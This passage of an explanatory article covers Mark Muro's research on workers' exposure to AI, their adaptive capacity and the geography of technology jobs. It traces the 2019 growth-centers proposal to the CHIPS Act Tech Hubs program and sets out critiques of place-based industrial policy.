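| Other secretaries and assistants (not legal or executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million were in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and 86 percent of them were women. So most of the professionals who feature prominently in Muro's exposure maps are not among the workers he and his coauthors now worry about most.

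The geography changes again. The share of workers with high exposure and low capacity was 2.9 percent in San Jose, below the metro average of 3.9 percent. It was highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and small state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and governments employ many clerks. But the differences were small, with 90 percent of areas between 3.1 and 5.2 percent.

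The book page at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which published the research, gives 3.3 million vulnerable workers instead of 6.1 million. That figure is almost certainly from an earlier draft. The catalog EconPapers lists Manning and Aguirre's chapter under 2025, and the full text with the larger figure is dated January 9, 2026. The draft covered 300 occupations and 91.9 percent of the workforce, while the January version covers 356 occupations and 95.9 percent.

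Manning and Aguirre don't explain the change, but wider coverage is probably only part of the reason. Ten occupations account for all 6.1 million workers, and general office clerks, at 22, are just below the cutoff of 25. If a small change in the data moved the clerks above 25, the total would fall by 2.5 million. The finding that clerical workers are the most vulnerable is much more reliable than any count of them, because it held up when Manning and Aguirre built the index in other ways.

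Manning and colleagues suggest governments could use such measures to help decide who is eligible for assistance. This seems risky, because an occupation's average hides large differences between people. Their own example is a 56-year-old network architect who has spent a whole career at one small company but would score as highly adaptable on the index.

The bigger limit is that the underlying research mostly covers layoffs in one company or area, where similar jobs survived elsewhere. In those cases, a secretary who loses a job can look for work as a clerk or receptionist. If AI reduced demand for all three at once, transferable skills would help much less, and the 26.5 million might not be as well placed as they look.

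Muro turned to the links between occupations in April 2026, working with Opportunity@Work, a group concerned with workers without four-year degrees. In *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026) found 15.6 million such workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. Nearly 11 million of them were in "Gateway" occupations, such as customer service, that have often led to better-paid work. If Gateway jobs disappeared, receptionists and cashiers who had hoped to move up through them would lose that route, even if they kept their own jobs.

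## Where technology jobs are, and proposals to spread them

Muro's exposure maps show whose work a technology might change. Since the 2015 study of advanced industries, he has also mapped the places that develop and sell the technology. The most influential result was a 2019 plan to build up new technology cities with federal money, which he wrote with Robert Atkinson and Jacob Whiton. Congress passed a much smaller version in 2022.

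### Robert Atkinson

Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and ran it for 20 years. ITIF (2026) announced that Daniel Castro succeeded him as president in May 2026 and that Atkinson is now a senior fellow there. Like Muro, he came to technology partly through the study of cities. ITIF's *Robert D. Atkinson* lists a doctorate in city and regional planning and an early study for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment on how information technology was changing metropolitan areas. He is also a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings. ITIF takes money from technology and telecom companies, according to a New York Times article preserved in News Sniffer's *A Few Cities Have Cornered Innovation Jobs. Can That Be Changed?* This funding is relevant because the 2019 plan included tax breaks for such companies.

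He and Muro had worked together since at least 2010, when they and three others wrote *Strengthening Clean Energy Competitiveness*, a report on energy research. That year Muro, Jenkins and Atkinson also asked Congress, in *Clean Energy Competes*, to fund regional clusters of clean energy firms. ITIF later published *Going Local*, the 2014 proposal on national laboratories.

### The case for growth centers

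In *The Case for Growth Centers*, Atkinson, Muro and Whiton (2019) started from the 50 advanced industries of the 2015 study and kept the 13 that did the most research. Companies in these "innovation industries" spent at least $20,000 per worker on research and development, and at least 45 percent of their workers were in STEM occupations.

Between 2005 and 2017, five metros (Boston, San Francisco, San Jose, Seattle and San Diego) accounted for more than 90 percent of the growth in innovation jobs. Their share of all such jobs rose from 17.6 to 22.8 percent. These figures imply that innovation employment grew by about 40 percent in the five metros and hardly at all in the rest of the country as a whole. Some other places gained jobs, but the bottom 90 percent of metros lost share.

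The authors attributed this to agglomeration, the advantages firms get from clustering together. Each new firm makes the place more attractive to the next. A company that moves alone to a cheaper city gives up those advantages, so none wants to go first. Their example was Amazon's search for a second headquarters. The company received 238 proposals and initially picked New York and Washington, which were expensive but safe.

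Their remedy was to choose eight to 10 growth centers and support them for 10 years, until they could keep growing without help. To show that there were enough plausible candidates, they screened all 382 US metros. A metro needed at least 500,000 residents and at least 0.5 percent of its jobs in innovation industries. They excluded New York, Los Angeles, Washington and fast-growing technology centers such as Austin, along with anywhere within 100 miles of an existing center, which ruled out Philadelphia and Baltimore. They then combined four measures into an "Eligibility Index," on which a score above zero meant above-average strength. Thirty-five metros in 19 states passed, including these four:

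| Metro | University STEM research per resident | Patents per 100,000 people | Adults with a bachelor's degree | STEM doctorates per 100,000 people | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madison, Wisconsin | $1,689 | 71.1 | 45.9% | 80.8 | 1.63 |
| Pittsburgh | $540 | 38.1 | 35.1% | 22.0 | 0.40 |
| Des Moines | $0 | 35.0 | 36.6% | 0.0 | 0.13 |
| Birmingham, Alabama | $482 | 9.8 | 30.5% | 8.0 | 0.05 |

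The index was only a rough demonstration. Des Moines passed with no university STEM research, although the authors considered strong university research close to essential. In the real competition, metros would have submitted plans to a federal agency, and outside experts would have ranked them.

Most of the money was for university research. Established centers such as Boston and the Research Triangle in North Carolina received almost $3 billion a year in federal research funding, so the authors set a target of $2 billion for each growth center. They assumed that a typical winner already received $750 million, which left a gap of $1.25 billion. Universities couldn't absorb that much at once, so the government would cover 10 percent of the gap in the first year, 20 percent in the second, and so on:

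$1.25 billion × (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0) = $6.875 billion per metro over 10 years

That averages $687 million a year for each metro, or almost $69 billion in total for 10 metros. Other measures brought the estimated cost to about $100 billion. They included a 30 percent tax credit for companies that pay for research at local universities and laboratories, 10,000 extra visas a year for skilled foreign workers, and lighter rules for testing products such as drones. An antitrust exemption would let companies agree to move to a growth center together, so that none would have to go first.

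Muro told Axios that the proposal was "not an attempt to put 300 troubled places on a Silicon Valley pathway."

### From proposal to law

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, took up the idea of technology hubs in the Endless Frontier Act, which set aside $10 billion for them. The bill originally called for eight to 10 hubs, as the 2019 plan had, but the legislation the Senate passed in June 2021 called for at least 18 on the same budget. Brookings' *Senate Republicans and Democrats agree* attributed the change to senators from smaller states, who wanted more towns and rural areas to get a share. The House version, which the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology reported in February 2022, required at least 10 hubs outside the leading technology centers, a third of them benefiting rural or other underserved communities.

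The Regional Tech Hubs program became law that August as part of the CHIPS and Science Act, which is better known for subsidizing semiconductor factories. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program.

| | 2019 proposal | Tech Hubs program |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 8 to 10 metros | 31 designated hubs, 18 of them chosen for large awards |
| Federal money | About $100 billion over 10 years | $10 billion authorized over five years; over $800 million provided by July 2026 |
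| Support per place | $687 million a year for research alone | Awards averaging $42 million in 2024 and $28 million in 2026, for up to five years |
| Main tools | University research, tax breaks, visas, lighter rules | Grants for training, startups, technology development and facilities |

The program kept the proposal's competition between regions and its focus on places outside the established centers, but at a small fraction of the scale. Spread over five years, an average 2024 award is $8.4 million a year, about one-eightieth of the research money that Atkinson, Muro and Whiton wanted for each metro. One reason is that Congress authorized up to $10 billion but appropriated less than a tenth of it.

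There is good evidence that Muro, Whiton and Atkinson influenced the law, though they share the credit. Bartik, Asquith and Bolter (2022), in *The CHIPS and Science Act offers funding for place-based policies*, called the program a descendant of two proposals, one by Muro, Whiton and Atkinson and the other by the MIT economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, had no reason to exaggerate Muro's influence, since he had designed a competing program for distressed areas that Congress included in the same act. The Congressional Research Service's *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs* (2022) also cited the growth-center figures when it briefed lawmakers on the two bills. Congress might still have acted without the 2019 report, because Gruber and Johnson had published a similar plan in a book the same year.

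### Awards, cancellations and new awards

The Economic Development Administration designated the 31 hubs in October 2023 and awarded $504 million to 12 of them in July 2024, according to its *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)*. The other 19 got $500,000 each. In its last days, the Biden administration announced six more large awards, worth over $200 million. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, rescinded them in 2025 and ordered a new competition. He called the process "rushed, opaque, and unfair" in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement.

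The EDA announced the results in July 2026. It intends to give $169 million to six hubs, for nuclear energy in Idaho and Wyoming, quantum technology around Illinois, biological manufacturing in Kansas City, drug manufacturing in Virginia, critical minerals in Missouri and forest products in Maine. FedScoop's *Commerce selects six Tech Hubs winners for re-awarded funds* reported that only the Missouri and Maine hubs had been among the six earlier winners. Hubs in Alabama, Oregon, Vermont and Washington State lost the money they had expected, and $51 million of the available $220 million went unused. The program is up for reauthorization in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

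The two sponsors of the 2019 plan have judged the program differently. Muro told FedScoop that the new awards showed Trump's commitment to "what is in fact a bipartisan project." ITIF's *Tech Hubs or Tech Dispersion?* (2025), published while Atkinson was still president, concluded that the original vision "has not been achieved." It counted awards from four overlapping federal programs in 48 states and proposed cutting the two main programs to no more than 15 centers combined. It also proposed limiting the money to technologies that matter in competition with China and gave wood products as an example of what to exclude, but the EDA chose forest products in Maine 18 months later.

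ITIF is more convincing on this point. It understated the funding, saying Congress had appropriated $200 million when the EDA had already awarded $504 million, but even $504 million is far too little to test the 2019 plan.

### Place-based industrial policy

Muro calls the wider approach "place-based industrial policy," or sometimes "strategy." Industrial policy is government support for chosen industries. In Muro's version, the government also chooses regions, on the theory that the country is wasting talent and research capacity outside a few rich metros. In a July 2024 article quoted by Teknovation.biz, a Tennessee business news site, Muro, Joseph Parilla and Francesca Ioffreda described the approach as a way to improve the nation's technology, competitiveness and security by spurring growth in new places.

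Under Muro's approach, a region qualifies because it could contribute something the country needs, and relief for its residents is a further benefit. Traditional regional aid goes to places because they are poor. In 2022 Muro and three Brookings colleagues put federal spending of the kind he favors at $80 billion, of which Tech Hubs is a small part. Feldman (2024) used that figure in slides on the history of place-based investment.

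### Mapping the AI industry

Muro has made the same argument about AI. *The Geography of AI* (2021), written with Sifan Liu, rated metros on seven measures of AI research and business activity, using data that included patents, federal research awards, company records and job postings. Brookings' *Five charts that reveal the geography of the AI economy* reported that the Bay Area was dominant or very strong on all seven measures and led the industry along with 13 "early adopter" metros. Other metros had narrower strengths, often in research.

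Muro and Shriya Methkupally expanded the study in Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (July 2025). They used 14 measures in three categories: talent (the supply of people with AI skills), innovation (research and the facilities it needs, such as computing power) and adoption (how much local organizations use AI). They then sorted 195 metros into six groups with similar profiles.

| Group | Metros | Profile |
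|---|---|---|
| Superstars | 2 | San Francisco and San Jose, far ahead on all three |
| Star Hubs | 28 | Strong on all three |
| Emerging Centers | 14 | Strong on two, still developing the third |
| Focused Movers | 29 | Strong on one |
| Nascent Adopters | 79 | Moderate on all three |
| Others | 43 | Behind on more than one |

The Bay Area had 13 percent of all AI-related job postings. In a follow-up that autumn, *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven*, Brookings reported that just 30 metros had two-thirds of them. Postings are an imperfect guide to hiring because they count advertised jobs, not filled ones.

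Muro and Methkupally suggested that the superstars support small technology companies and consider helping displaced workers, that the next two groups improve access to affordable computing, and that places at the bottom start with basic AI literacy. They also wanted national support for regional AI clusters.

The case for intervening depends on how quickly AI would spread without help. The follow-up cites research by Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that a new technology can take around 50 years to spread fully, and that the places that pioneer it keep its most skilled jobs for decades. These findings support Muro's argument against waiting, but they are less encouraging about his remedy, because they suggest that a region could adopt AI widely and still not get the industry's best jobs.

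### Arguments against spreading the jobs

Many economists would object that technology firms cluster for a good reason. *The Case for Growth Centers* itself provides figures that support this objection. In 2017, innovation industries produced $371,306 per worker in the 20 metros with the most innovation jobs, compared with $246,265 in the bottom three-quarters of metros. Moving jobs from the leading metros to the lower group might therefore reduce national output. Atkinson and colleagues replied that both too much and too little regional inequality harm growth, and that high costs in the leading centers were already driving investment to cities such as Bangalore and Vancouver instead of Indianapolis or Detroit.

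That is a reasonable theory, but it supports their case only if the United States has passed the point where concentration does more harm than good, and expensive housing in San Jose doesn't establish that. On the other hand, the productivity gap probably overstates the loss from moving, since companies and workers that were already the most productive may have chosen the big centers.

Josh Lerner, a Harvard Business School professor, advised government to cut taxes, spend heavily on research and "get out of the way," in a passage that Atkinson and colleagues quoted. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that government efforts alone don't attract people. Atkinson and colleagues agreed that a hub can almost never start from nothing, which is why they chose metros with existing strengths. They also pointed out that federal money had helped build today's technology centers. Military research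 revived Boston after its textile and shoe industries declined, and defense contracts and laboratories helped Silicon Valley grow.

These examples show that federal money can help a hub grow. But they are all successes, and the authors acknowledged that the federal government mostly hadn't set out to create hubs. Reason's *Joe Biden's Plan for 31 Subsidized 'Tech Hubs'* argued that deliberate attempts have a poor record. Bartik and colleagues suggested testing the new program fairly by scoring every application, then comparing jobs and earnings in places that just made the cutoff with those in places that just missed it.

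The political objection has held up best. Atkinson and colleagues knew that a similar policy had failed in the 1960s, partly because politicians spread the money too widely and gave it to places with little chance of success. To avoid this, they proposed an independent panel modeled on the commission that chose which military bases to close. Congress instead roughly doubled the number of hubs and wrote geographic quotas into the law, and then one administration canceled another's choices. No metro in Maine, Virginia or Wyoming was on the 2019 list of 35 candidates, yet all three states share in the 2026 awards. Those hubs may still succeed, but the selection looks much more like the 1960s policy than like the one Muro proposed.

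Others think the money should go where need is greatest. Bartik and colleagues wanted the program to favor distressed areas such as Detroit over booming ones such as Minneapolis, and to reserve jobs for disadvantaged residents. They estimated that good development programs create a job for about $55,000. At that rate, the $800 million provided so far would pay for roughly 15,000 jobs nationwide. Atkinson and colleagues replied that a successful center would help poorer towns nearby through commuting and supply chains, as Boston had helped Worcester. They conceded that the most distressed places would need other programs.

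A related view is that aid should follow people wherever they live. The sociologist Robert Manduca has argued for adjusting large national programs, such as those for poverty and workforce training, to do more for struggling regions. Brookings endorsed this in its 2021 commentary on the Senate vote, as an addition to the hubs. In his January 2019 automation report, Muro also proposed an adjustment benefit paid directly to displaced workers, which would help someone who loses a job to AI more than a technology hub in another city would.
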